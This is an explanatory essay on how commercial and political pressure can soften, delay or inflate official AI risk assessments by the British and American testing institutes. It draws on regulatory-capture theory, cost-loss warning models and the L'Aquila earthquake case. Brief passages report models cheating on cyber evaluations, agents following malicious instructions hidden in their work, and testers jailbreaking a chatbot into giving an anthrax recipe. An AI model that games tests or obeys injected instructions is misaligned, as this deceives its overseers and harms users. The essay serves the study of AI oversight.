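# Commercial and political pressure on official assessments of AI risk

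## What is an official assessment of AI risk, and where can pressure enter?

An official assessment of AI risk is a statement about the dangers of artificial intelligence by a government body or a panel that governments set up. Governments rarely produced such assessments before November 2023, when Britain and the United States each founded an institute to test AI systems. Their readers include ministers deciding whether to regulate and members of the public, most of whom cannot run the tests themselves.

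A finding that a new AI system helps people break into computer networks can delay its sale, and a clean result can speed it up. The companies being tested and their investors therefore have a stake in what an assessment says, as do governments, since most want their own AI industry to grow. The main worry is softening, which means making a risk message weaker than its authors' evidence warrants by delaying it, rewording it, leaving parts out or not publishing it. These interests can also lead to exaggerated warnings, since a government may welcome an alarming report on a rival country's product. An institute that stays silent may have a good reason for doing so.

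### Four kinds of assessment

The narrowest kind of official assessment is the model evaluation, which tests what one AI system can do and how it behaves. For a recent example, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports how the British and American testing institutes examined a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The testers had Kimi K3 attack a simulated corporate network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and finished the task in one attempt out of ten.

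A national risk report combines many such results to describe where the technology is heading. UK AISI published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, based on two years of evaluations. The US may produce a similar report. The White House told the Associated Press that President Trump had commissioned PCAST, a panel of outside advisers on science and technology, to report on AI risks (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, 2026).

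An international scientific synthesis reviews existing research instead of running tests. The main one is the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. UK AISI coordinated the interim version, published in May 2024, and full editions followed in 2025 and 2026. Dozens of governments have an interest in the report's wording, whereas a model evaluation may be unwelcome to only one company.

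The last and least obvious kind of official assessment is the list of risks in a regulatory code. The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI names four risks that signatories must assess in their most advanced models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the system; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Putting a risk on that list amounts to an official judgement that it is serious, and it creates work for companies. A risk that is dropped from the list may get no systematic testing, even if scientists consider it serious.

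### The two testing institutes

The American institute has had three names. President Biden created it by executive order in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, as MeriTalk reported in *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*. By October 2026 it was called CAISSI, because another order had told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". ExecutiveGov describes this change in *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. CAISI is still the most convenient name, because most of the institute's published model evaluations date from when it was called that.

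The two parts of CAISSI's mandate are in tension. According to the NIST unit's official web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it leads evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It is also industry's main point of contact in the government, and it represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". The same staff therefore have to both examine companies and help them. A body can do both jobs honestly, and the arrangement is not capture, the state in which a public body serves the industry it oversees more than the public.

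CAISI cannot force anyone to cooperate. Biden's order had required companies to share safety data with the federal government, but Trump repealed it within hours of taking office, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). Cooperation is now voluntary, and three more developers agreed in May 2026 to evaluations before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one eighth of the British institute's. In November 2026 the centre still had no permanent head, and the director of NIST was also running it.

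Britain's institute began with a meeting in Downing Street in 2023 between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose systems). Sunak announced it that November as the AI Safety Institute, and it is now called the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that it has about 100 employees and £360 million of government money. That sum evidently covers more than one year, since $10 million is one eighth of the British budget, which puts the annual figure at about $80 million. The institute's researchers work on cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons and the manipulation of human behaviour. The investor Ian Hogarth, who co-founded the institute and now chairs it,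 invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute.

UK AISI is larger than CAISI but has no more legal power. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI cannot compel a company to share a model. Developers also do not tell it how they train their best systems. Its pre-deployment access, meaning permission to examine a system before release, is based on voluntary agreements and therefore depends on the continued goodwill of the companies and the American government.

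### One evaluation, from access to release

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a useful example because its appendices describe how the testers worked. Z.ai, a company in Beijing, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 as an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights, the file of numbers that makes the model work. CAISI downloaded them from the sharing site Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers, so it needed nothing from Z.ai. It did depend on the developers of the American models it used for comparison, because it ran the capability tests on OpenAI and Anthropic models with the outer layer of safeguards switched off, a configuration the public cannot get.

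CAISI then gave the model nine sets of tasks in hacking, software, science and mathematics, and tested its safeguards separately. To check their set-up, the testers reproduced two of the scores that Z.ai had reported. They also used Z.ai's recommended instructions for the mathematics problems, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without them. Results therefore depend partly on testing decisions that few readers will examine.

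The testers then pooled the scores with item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability. On CAISI's scale, a lead of *d* points multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(*d*/400). If one model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points stronger has odds of 10 to 1 and solves it about 91% of the time.

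Drafters have latitude in how they describe such numbers. CAISI called GLM-5.2 "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release. It also found the model roughly level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025, and so about half a year behind. Either finding could have been the headline. An author could also make the gap between two models look smaller or larger, without falsifying anything, by choosing which test to emphasize. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 89.6%. On PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, they scored 41.7% and 80.1%.

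CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but never refused in ten tasks that involved building working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). A summary of the model's safeguards that included only the first finding would also have been accurate but badly misleading.

Clearance, the stage at which superiors and other agencies read a draft, leaves the fewest traces. CAISI's report is dated 8 July, and NIST (2026) released it on 17 July. The report gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so someone edited it after the date it bears. That edit is harmless, but readers can't tell from the dates whether there were others.

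### Four points at which pressure can act

Pressure can affect whether anyone studies a question at all, before any test begins. The White House's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate advanced Chinese models and publish the results, as the Commerce Department noted in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The instruction is open, but a centre with $10 million a year can study only a limited number of questions, and the ones it never reaches leave no draft for a later inquiry to find. The phrase "demonstrable risks" in CAISI's mandate might also steer staff away from dangers that nobody has yet demonstrated. The evidence so far is mixed. In October 2026 the centre helped to write guidance on AI agents that act against their operators' rules, which is not a conventional risk.

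Pressure can also enter through timing, because a late warning can lose most of its use even if its wording is unchanged. UK AISI and CAISI released their findings on Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, when Moonshot AI planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July. Readers could still ask the company to withhold the weights, or prepare for their release, before copies spread that nobody could recall. UK AISI was even quicker in April, when it released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model.

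Pressure can also enter through wording, and the clearest example from CAISI's own output overstates the evidence of risk. In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions hidden in their work. Those results are serious, but Lutnick's statement in the same NIST press release went further, saying that they show why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Tests of three models from one company cannot establish that about foreign AI in general, and American developers stood to gain from the broader claim.

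The last point where pressure can enter is publication. UK AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies, according to The New York Times. Results can therefore exist well before the public hears of them. In July 2026, AISI published what it described as its first public analysis of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking. It put the gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in internal evaluations of models released between January and September 2025. Nothing suggests that anyone pressured the institute to withhold the earlier figures, but outsiders could not have known to ask for them.

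### Legitimate reasons for silence

Weak evidence is the most common good reason to wait. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 has the word "preliminary" in its title. It explains that the assessors ran only a selection of tests because of how the model was hosted, and that their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Even scores that look settled can differ between reports. CAISI's report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on that benchmark, while the August 2026 version of the Kimi K3 page gives the same model 24%, presumably because the set-up differed.

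Models can also spoil a test. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a careful institute has to read through what a model did before trusting the score. Methods for answering some of the most serious questions are still being developed. In November, the American centre was asking for public comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring uplift, the extra help an AI system gives someone attempting a task.

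Publishing some details would help attackers. A New York Times reporter watched four British testers get a chatbot to give a recipe for anthrax, and the newspaper agreed to withhold the chatbot's name. The institute tells the company about such flaws, and the company tries to repair them and reports back. Publishing before the repair would let anyone use the method. Test questions also need some protection, because a developer who has seen them can train a model on the answers.

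Companies also share material in confidence. ExecutiveGov, writing about CAISI's work with the non-profit OpenMined, notes that intellectual property, data protection or national security can prevent evaluators from sharing models, data or tests. If an institute leaked trade secrets, developers with no legal duty to cooperate would stop cooperating.

Each of these reasons for withholding results has a limit that an outsider can check. An institute may need to keep a recipe for anthrax secret, but it can still disclose that a chatbot supplied one. A flaw stops being a reason for delay once the company has fixed it, and weak evidence calls for more testing rather than an end to the inquiry. An outsider can also check whether the institute applies its reasons evenly. If it holds back unwelcome results as preliminary but publishes welcome ones at the same stage, their being preliminary is not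 the real reason for holding them back.

### How strong is the evidence of pressure?

People who soften a report rarely announce it, so some claims of pressure can be supported much better than others. These claims fall into four grades, from strongest to weakest.

1. Drafts or edits on the record. Anyone can lay the earlier text beside the later one and read the difference. This settles what changed, though not always who wanted the change.
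2. Named testimony, or the finding of an inquiry. A witness may have a grudge or a poor memory, but readers know who is speaking and colleagues can contradict the account. UK AISI's letter of September 2026, which said that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, is a statement of this grade.
3. Anonymous sources in the press. The reporter knows who they are and the reader does not, which makes their motives hard to judge. The claim in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* that officials told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its model assessments stands here, and it needs care, because NIST lists work on three Chinese models from the months that followed.
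4. Inference from timing alone. A report comes out late, or shortly after a company complained. Holidays, staff shortages and slow lawyers produce the same pattern, so timing can justify a question and very little else.

The grades measure how well a claim is supported, not how much harm the act did, and they apply to both inflated and softened warnings. A single episode may earn one grade for the act and a lower one for the motive. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Within a week the announcement was gone from its website, which Reuters confirmed by checking the link for *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The removal is therefore on the record. Only unnamed people have said that the White House ordered it, pending a new executive order, and they said so in the same June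 article that reported the halt. Anyone arguing that the order to remove the announcement served a company's commercial interest would so far have only the dates as evidence.

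## Why would an official body soften or delay a warning it believes?

We can work out what a given set of incentives would lead an official to do, even though we can't infer an official's motives from a late or mild report. This explains how honest people can hold back a warning they believe, and why the same people might warn too readily a year later.

### When is a warning worth giving?

Suppose a hazard is real with probability *p*. If it is real, a warning averts a loss *L*. If it isn't, the warning does harm *C*, because people take precautions for nothing or a company holds back a harmless product. On average, a warning averts a loss of *pL* and does harm of (1 − *p*)*C*, so it does more good than harm when *p* is above *C*/(*C* + *L*). If *C* is 1 and *L* is 9, the threshold is 1/10. An official who puts the probability at 15% should then warn, even though the hazard probably doesn't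 exist. The numbers here and in the worked examples that follow are illustrative, not estimates.

Meteorologists use a similar rule. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies it to Aesop's shepherd boy. When six villagers run up the hill, each loses an hour's work worth $10, or $60 in total. A wolf would take about three sheep worth $200 each, or $600 in total. The boy should therefore shout if he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. (The villagers lose the hour's work whether or not there is a wolf, so the threshold is *C*/*L*. This equals *C*/(*C* + *L*) if *L* instead means what the villagers save after subtracting the cost of the run.) A boy who followed this rule might raise as many as nine false alarms for every real wolf and still serve the village well.

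An official's losses from a wrong decision rarely match the public's. Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm to the public, and the official counts that plus another 5 for complaints, a smaller budget and a stalled career. Suppose the official also feels only half of the loss from a missed hazard, perhaps because it would fall on other people some years later. The Mercatus Center, an American think tank, describes such regulators as myopic because they favour results that arrive during their own tenure. This official warns only if the hazard's probability, *p*, is above 6/10.5, or about 0.57.

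| The official's situation | Felt cost of a false alarm | Felt loss from a missed hazard | Warns above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same stakes as the public | 1 | 9 | 0.10 |
| Feels half the loss | 1 | 4.5 | 0.18 |
| Penalty of 5 for a false alarm | 6 | 9 | 0.40 |
| Penalty of 5 and half the loss | 6 | 4.5 | 0.57 |
| After a disaster | 1 | 49 | 0.02 |
| After a disaster, with the penalty of 5 | 6 | 49 | 0.11 |

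The penalty does more harm than the indifference. When the probability is between 0.10 and 0.57, the official believes the public would be better off with a warning but still has a reason not to give one. At a probability of 0.3, for example, the public's average loss is 2.7 if the official stays silent and 0.7 if the official gives a warning.

The distortion reverses after a disaster, when newspapers and legislators punish anyone who missed the signs. If the official now feels a loss of 49 from missing the next disaster, the threshold for warning falls to 1/50. The Mercatus Center also attributes over-caution to availability bias, which leads regulators to overestimate the risk of whatever has recently gone wrong. An official under both pressures has a threshold of 0.11, which is close to the right one only by luck.

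A reward can inflate a warning even more easily. Suppose a minister welcomes any alarming report on a foreign product, and this approval is worth 1 to an official who otherwise has the same stakes as the public. The approval cancels the loss from a false alarm, so the official gains by warning at any probability above zero.

### Sound reasons to wait

An official can have a good reason to warn only when the probability of harm passes a high threshold, because a warning works only if people act on it. Roulston and Smith changed the standard model so that fewer people respond as false alarms become more common. In their simplest version, the share of people who respond equals the warning threshold, and the best threshold for a cheap precaution is about 58%. The British Met Office used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather. An outsider who saw a body warn only above 57%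 couldn't tell from that number whether its staff were protecting their careers or the body's credibility.

The credibility defence has limits. In Roulston and Smith's model, raising the warning threshold to 60% cut the expected cost by less than 5% when the public was very intolerant of false alarms and confident forecasts were rare. A forecaster can avoid the problem by publishing the probability instead of a plain warning, so that readers can apply their own thresholds. *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) reports earlier findings that such probabilities can improve people's decisions, although the decisions still fall short of the best possible.

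Delay can also serve the public if better evidence is coming. At *p* = 0.3, warning at once is worth 2.0 on average (a benefit of 2.7 minus a harm of 0.7). Suppose that one more test would settle the question, but that waiting for it loses a share *w* of the benefit. Waiting is then worth 2.7 × (1 − *w*), which is more than 2.0 if *w* is below about a quarter. The official with the penalty of 5 and half the felt loss would wait for the test even if the delay lost nearly all of the benefit. A request for more evidence can therefore be sound or self-protective, depending largely on how much the people who needed the warning lose in the meantime.

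Officials can also pass off a political delay as an ordinary one. A book review from the Cato Institute, a think tank, describes a White House that said the late announcement of a rule and other measures was a coincidence. Seven administration officials confirmed in interviews that politics had played a role.

### What can a reader infer from silence?

Readers usually see only whether a body warned. Suppose 200 of 1,000 possible hazards are serious, so a reader initially gives each one a 20% chance of being serious. A body free of pressure issues warnings for 90% of the serious hazards and, by mistake, 10% of the harmless ones. That makes 180 correct warnings and 80 false alarms, so a reader who hears a warning should put the chance that the hazard is serious at 180/260, or about 69%. The body stays silent on the other 740 hazards, of which only 20, or about 3%, are serious.

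Suppose a body under pressure warns about 30% of the serious hazards and 2% of the harmless ones. It gives 76 warnings, 60 of them correct, and stays silent about the other 924 cases, 140 of which are serious. The table also includes a body that warns too readily, for comparison.

| Body | Warns if serious | Warns if harmless | Danger after a warning | Danger after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
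| Free | 90% | 10% | 69% | 3% |
| Pressured | 30% | 2% | 79% | 15% |
| Over-eager | 98% | 60% | 29% | 1% |

A warning from an official body under pressure to stay quiet deserves more belief than one from a body free of that pressure, because officials under pressure speak up only when the evidence is very strong. Dismissing the warning because the body is compromised would be a mistake. The body's silence, however, is little reassurance. If a body is too eager to warn, its warnings deserve less belief and its silence is more reassuring.

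Whether a silent body is free of pressure can change what a reader should do. A reader who takes precautions at a 10% risk can skip them after silence from the free body (3%) but should still take them after silence from the pressured one (15%). If the reader can't tell which body it is and gives the two even odds, the risk after silence is just under 10%. New evidence of pressure would then be enough to justify precautions, even with no news about the hazard itself. If the body never examined the hazard, its silence is not evidence either way, and the reader should stay at 20%.

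### How the penalty reaches the official

The most obvious reasons are money and careers. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, notes that an agency may depend on the firms it oversees for funding, that firms may support legislators who then pressure the agency, and that officials may hope for better-paid jobs in the industry. The US Office of Thrift Supervision collected fees from the banks it supervised and, according to Kwak, seemed to court them with the promise of lax regulation. It let one bank, IndyMac, backdate a capital injection to look healthier than it was. Threats can also work. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, describe models in which firms deter a public-spirited regulator by threatening political or legal retaliation.

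The economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) gives the classic explanation of why firms press harder than the public does. It argues that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and have it run mainly for their own benefit. Its example is American limits on oil imports, which cost consumers $5 billion or more a year. The oil companies had a great deal at stake and could organize, while each voter lost a little and had hardly any reason to study the subject.

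Stigler was writing about rules that affect prices and competition, but a risk warning creates the same imbalance. A company that loses sales because of a warning knows it immediately and can complain, while most of the people a warning would have protected don't know they needed it. Officials can therefore count on hearing about a false alarm, but they hear about a missed hazard only if it turns into a disaster.

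A company with influence over an official assessment may want it to be more alarming or less. Stigler thought that established firms liked regulation because it kept out competitors, and pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not admitted a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. By that reasoning, an established company might welcome a frightening assessment if the resulting rules were harder on newcomers. Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for the opposite case, in which firms weaken rules that cost them money, and they think most recent complaints about capture concern this kind.

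A company can also gain influence by submitting more information than officials can handle. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, studied how American agencies write environmental rules. The law requires them to consider everything submitted, and well-funded parties send letters, technical comments, follow-up memoranda and petitions until the staff can't keep up. Public-interest groups run out of money and expertise and drop out, so the agency hears mainly from one side. Wagner calls this information capture. It can happen even to officials who are determined to resist it, and even when nobody intends to manipulate them. A testing institute may have no such legal duty, but it still has to answer technical objections from a company that knows its own system far better than the testers do. Each answer takes time, so the most likely result is delay.

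Unlike these routes, Kwak's "cultural capture" requires officials to change their minds about the danger. Engstrom (2013) describes the general idea as a "creeping colonization of ideas", by which an industry gets its regulators to think as it does. Kwak proposes that regulators lean towards positions held by people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status and people they know socially. In one of the experiments he cites as evidence, researchers divided participants into "stars" and "no-stars", supposedly by their scores on a trivia quiz but in fact more or less at random, and the stars got better offers when the others were dividing up money. Kwak also describes a 2010 visit to a large bank by the team setting up a new consumer protection bureau. An employee of the bank's regulator was also present, and said "No, I'm one of you" when a bank executive mistook the employee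 for a member of the team.

In terms of the warning rule, cultural capture lowers the official's estimate of *p*, and it may also raise the threshold by making the loss look smaller. An official affected in this way would sincerely deny having softened anything. Kwak's experiments show that group loyalty and status influence small decisions among strangers, but not how much they influence a trained specialist who has test results to consult. This is probably the weakest part of his argument.

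The last route is self-censorship, in which officials go easy on a company without any order or bribe. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) models this with an electricity regulator who must decide whether to be tough on a company's prices or leave them alone. Being tough is right if the company's costs have fallen. The company knows its costs, but the regulator has only an imperfect signal of them, which is more accurate for abler regulators. Regulators want to decide well, but they also want their peers and future employers to think them competent. The company exploits this by publicizing a regulator's mistakes when the regulator has been too tough and keeping quiet when the regulator has been too lenient.

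Less able regulators then have a reason to be lenient whatever the evidence shows. But if they were always lenient, a tough decision would mark a regulator as able, and they would want to be tough. So they sometimes follow the evidence and sometimes are lenient regardless, while able regulators always try to follow it. This produces too many lenient decisions, and the problem gets worse the more regulators care about their reputations.

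Leaver tested the idea on American state utility commissions. If companies bribe regulators, and find it cheaper to bribe those with long terms of office, then longer terms should lead to fewer price reviews when costs are falling. If regulators are avoiding criticism, longer terms should lead to more reviews, as Leaver found. Moving from a five-year to a six-year term raised the chance of a review by about 12 percentage points where operating costs were lowest. An extra year was also associated with a saving of around $20 a year for the average household. These results are evidence against one specific form of capture in one industry, and the study did not directly examine safety warnings.

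The model applies fairly well to AI testing, though. A company will protest a false alarm but has no reason to publicize a hazard that testers missed. The staff who are least sure of their evidence would be the most likely to soften a warning, and they would do it without being ordered to, so an investigator would find no order. Leaver quotes a manager in Britain's National Health Service who had no intention of "making a mistake that someone can criticize me on".

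### The case against capture theory

Carpenter and Moss accept that capture happens but complain that people allege it far more often than they prove it. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, because it would come round to the railways' view. The letter shows only that one interested observer expected the railways to capture the commission, but writers have quoted it ever since as evidence that they did.

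Stigler's statistics have a similar weakness. He found that American states in the early 1930s allowed heavier trucks where railway journeys were longer, and he inferred that railways had obtained strict limits where trucks threatened their short-haul business. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that thinly populated states would tend to have long railway journeys and less danger from heavy trucks, so legislators who cared only about public safety might have chosen the same limits.

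Carpenter and Moss would require three things of anyone who alleges capture. Applied to an official assessment of AI risk, they would look roughly like this:

1. A benchmark for what the public interest required, stated clearly enough that someone could show it to be wrong. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests taking it from statutes. For an institute without a detailed statute, the benchmark might be its own published criteria or an earlier draft.
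2. A shift away from that benchmark and towards the company's interest, such as a finding that disappeared between drafts.
3. Action by the company, taken with the intention of causing the shift and effective enough to explain an appreciable part of it. A letter asking for the deletion would count if testimony or minutes connected it with the edit. A motive alone would not.

Few cases pass the test for regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest among American examples, but even there they find the third element hard to establish. In *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, Shapiro thinks the 2010 BP oil spill suggests a clear case, because the agency failed abjectly and the companies had considerable influence over it. Carpenter and Moss also consider capture plausible there, but they would want evidence connecting the influence to the failure.

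The benchmark may be the hardest part to supply for AI, because experts disagree so much about the risks. Kwak had the same difficulty with banks. In the 1990s a customer sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card, and during the case the bank's federal regulator proposed a rule that favoured the bank. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator. The regulator's action looks like capture, but Kwak concedes that someone could honestly believe that freeing banks from fifty sets of state limits would make credit cheaper.

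A strict standard will miss some real cases, as Carpenter and Moss acknowledge. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) admits that he can't isolate the effect of social influence on any particular decision. Two years earlier, he had argued that the possibility of such influence still deserves attention, because rules that guard only against bribery don't address any other kind. That seems like a good reason for precautions, but it can't support an accusation against a particular agency.

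Much of the dispute also disappears if the claim is only that a report understates its authors' evidence. Supporting that claim requires a benchmark and a shift away from it, but no proof of what a company did or intended. An official can soften a report without any company acting, for example by deleting a paragraph to avoid a complaint that nobody has made yet. The cause still matters for choosing a remedy. Short terms of office and limits on later employment are standard protections against capture, but Leaver's results suggest that short terms can make officials more afraid of criticism.

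A long record could establish the shift even without drafts. If a body should have a 90% chance of warning about each serious hazard, the chance that it would warn about three or fewer out of ten is roughly 1 in 110,000, assuming the cases are independent. But governments have been testing frontier AI only since late 2023, and for most of the hazards they have examined, nobody can yet say whether the hazard was serious.

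## Do public warnings cause panic?

Officials who hold back bad news often say they fear causing panic. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the utility's representatives did not tell the public, or even government officials, how serious it was. Clarke (2002), in *Panic*, reports that they were trying to "ease the level of panic and concern". If frightened people really do hurt themselves and each other, a testing institute has a legitimate reason to withhold an alarming result about an AI system.

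*The Sociology of Panic* (Quarantelli, 2001) describes two main meanings of "panic". Some writers use the word for extreme and groundless fear, and others for flight in which people abandon even the strongest social norms, as when parents leave small children behind to save themselves. The argument for official silence depends mostly on the risk of such flight, because fear alone does much less damage and may lead people to take sensible precautions.

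### How people behave in disasters

In 1977 a fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky killed 165 people. The sociologist Norris Johnson found that guests queued calmly at the side exits until smoke and fire entered the room. Some then screamed, pushed or jumped over tables, but they did not fight the people in front of them. Clarke, who retells the study, thinks more guests would have survived if they had felt urgency sooner.

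False news broadcasts are a closer test of how people respond to warnings. The standard example of mass panic is an American radio play about an invasion from Mars. Quarantelli points out that only 12% of its audience gave the story any credence, and that the best-known study relied on newspapers, not its own survey, for its accounts of people fleeing. A Swedish station later broadcast a fictitious news programme about a nuclear accident, and within an hour other media were reporting widespread panic. Researchers who surveyed the audience found that fewer than 10% had believed the programme, fewer than 1% had acted on it and nobody had fled.

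Few listeners believed either story, so we can't learn much from either about warnings that people do believe. *Behavioral response to mobile phone evacuation alerts* (2025) examines a more useful case, the February 2024 wildfires in Valparaíso, Chile, which killed 137 people. A summary of the research, *Use of mobile phone data to measure behavioral response*, describes how 580,000 phones moved after the authorities sent evacuation messages. Connections fell by 80% within 90 minutes of the first alerts, which the researchers interpreted as people leaving. Many people also left areas that had received no warning, and they may have congested the roads. Leaving a burning hillside isn't panic, but a warning can still do harm if people who aren't in danger act on it and get in the way of those who are.

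The evidence that panic is rare is broad but not very systematic. Quarantelli, who co-founded the Disaster Research Center in Delaware, told Clarke that nearly 700 field studies had found only "a very few marginal instances" of anything like panic. *Common Misconceptions about Disasters* reaches a similar conclusion about more than 500 events, but the same centre studied them, so the two findings are hardly independent. Clarke admits that nobody has surveyed disasters fully enough to provide statistical evidence. Researchers also can't interview people who died. Still, if mass flight were common, researchers who spent decades looking for it should have found more than a few doubtful cases.

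*Common Misconceptions about Disasters* says that panic does occur when several conditions coincide: people think they are about to be trapped in a confined space, the escape routes seem to be closing quickly, flight looks like the only way to survive, and nobody is there to help. People with no hope of escape, such as the crew of a sunken submarine, tend not to panic. Someone who reads that an AI system can plan a cyber attack is in none of these situations.

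An official who talks of panic over AI may mean something else, such as a hasty law or a public that turns against the technology altogether. Disaster research doesn't rule out such reactions. Clarke accepts that societies have overreacted to witches, drugs and sex, which scholars call moral panics. But whether a law would be hasty is a political judgement, and an official who withholds the evidence makes that judgement for everyone else.

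Officials can also panic. Clarke and Chess (2008), in *Elites and Panic*, propose that people in power may fear panic, cause it or panic themselves, drawing examples from the American anthrax attacks of 2001. They describe their argument as "evocative, not definitive", so it can't be used to estimate how often officials overreact. *Fear of Fear* (2003), a column on risk communication, uses the phrase "panic panic" for the alarm officials feel when they wrongly think the public is about to panic. According to a note added in 2005, experts who knew a tsunami might be crossing the Indian Ocean in December 2004 gave no warning because they feared panic. This is a grave accusation, and motive is usually very hard to prove. The evidence is much fuller for L'Aquila, where the record includes minutes, television interviews and a telephone recording.

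### The L'Aquila earthquake

L'Aquila is a medieval city in central Italy that earthquakes largely destroyed in 1461 and 1703. Small tremors began there in October 2008 and grew more frequent, from 69 in January 2009 to 100 in March (Hall, 2011, *At Fault?*). Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, alarmed many residents by predicting earthquakes from radon gas, a method that nobody has shown to work. He says that on 30 March civil protection officials cited him for spreading alarm and forbade him to make public statements.

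A stronger shock, of magnitude 4.1, struck that afternoon. Guido Bertolaso, head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, called a meeting of the government's expert commission on major risks for the next day. Space Daily reported on a recording, purportedly of a 30 March phone call between Bertolaso and a regional official. In the transcript, he calls the meeting a "media event", held to reassure people and not because anyone was worried.

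The meeting lasted an hour. According to the minutes, Enzo Boschi, the head of the national geophysics institute, said an earthquake like the one in 1703 was unlikely in the short term but nobody could totally exclude it. Prosecutors later said the experts hardly discussed the city's buildings, although one of the experts had led a 1999 survey that put more than 550 of the city's masonry buildings at medium to high risk of collapse. The commission did not issue its usual formal statement, and nobody prepared the minutes until after the earthquake.

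Instead, the public heard largely from Bernardo De Bernardinis, Bertolaso's deputy. He told a television interviewer that there was "no danger", and that scientists kept assuring him the tremors were a good sign because they discharged energy. When the journalist suggested a glass of wine, he agreed and recommended the local Montepulciano. Several of the scientists have pointed out that he said this before the meeting, so he can't have been summarizing it. Two of them told prosecutors that they strongly disagreed with the claim about discharging energy.

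Late on 5 April another strong tremor shook the city. When Vincenzo Vittorini, a surgeon, was growing up, his father took the family outdoors whenever the ground moved. This time Vittorini remembered the reassurances and persuaded his wife and nine-year-old daughter to stay in. At 3:32 the next morning their building collapsed in a magnitude 6.3 earthquake that killed 309 people, including his wife and daughter.

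A truthful message would have been hard to write. The engineer Giuseppe Grandori and his colleagues had found that in three other parts of Italy, a medium-sized shock in a swarm came before a major earthquake about 2% of the time, so about 98 alarms in 100 would be false. By the warning rule in the previous section, a 2% chance justifies a precaution if the loss it averts is more than 49 times the loss it causes. Spending a night in the car might well have met that test for a family in a fragile old building, but evacuating the whole city for weeks probably would not have.

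The prosecutor charged De Bernardinis and six experts with manslaughter. More than 5,000 members of the scientific community signed an open letter arguing that the men essentially faced charges for failing to predict an earthquake. The prosecutor denied this, arguing that the law required them to assess the risk, including the state of the buildings, and that they had given the public "incomplete, imprecise, and contradictory information". In October 2012 the court convicted all seven and sentenced them to six years, two more than the prosecution had asked for. Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed* reports that the judge, Marco Billi, blamed them for their "conscious and uncritical" part in a "media operation" that Bertolaso had ordered. *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial* reports that the court treated their information as the main, and perhaps the only, reason the victims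 stayed at home that night.

An appeal court cleared the six experts in November 2014. It upheld some of the charges against De Bernardinis, the official who had claimed the experts' authority when he reassured the public, but cut his sentence to two years and suspended it (Mackinnon, 2014). A year later, Italy's Supreme Court confirmed the acquittals (INGV, *Verdict of the Supreme Court*) and upheld De Bernardinis's conviction (Physics Today, *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case*, 2015).

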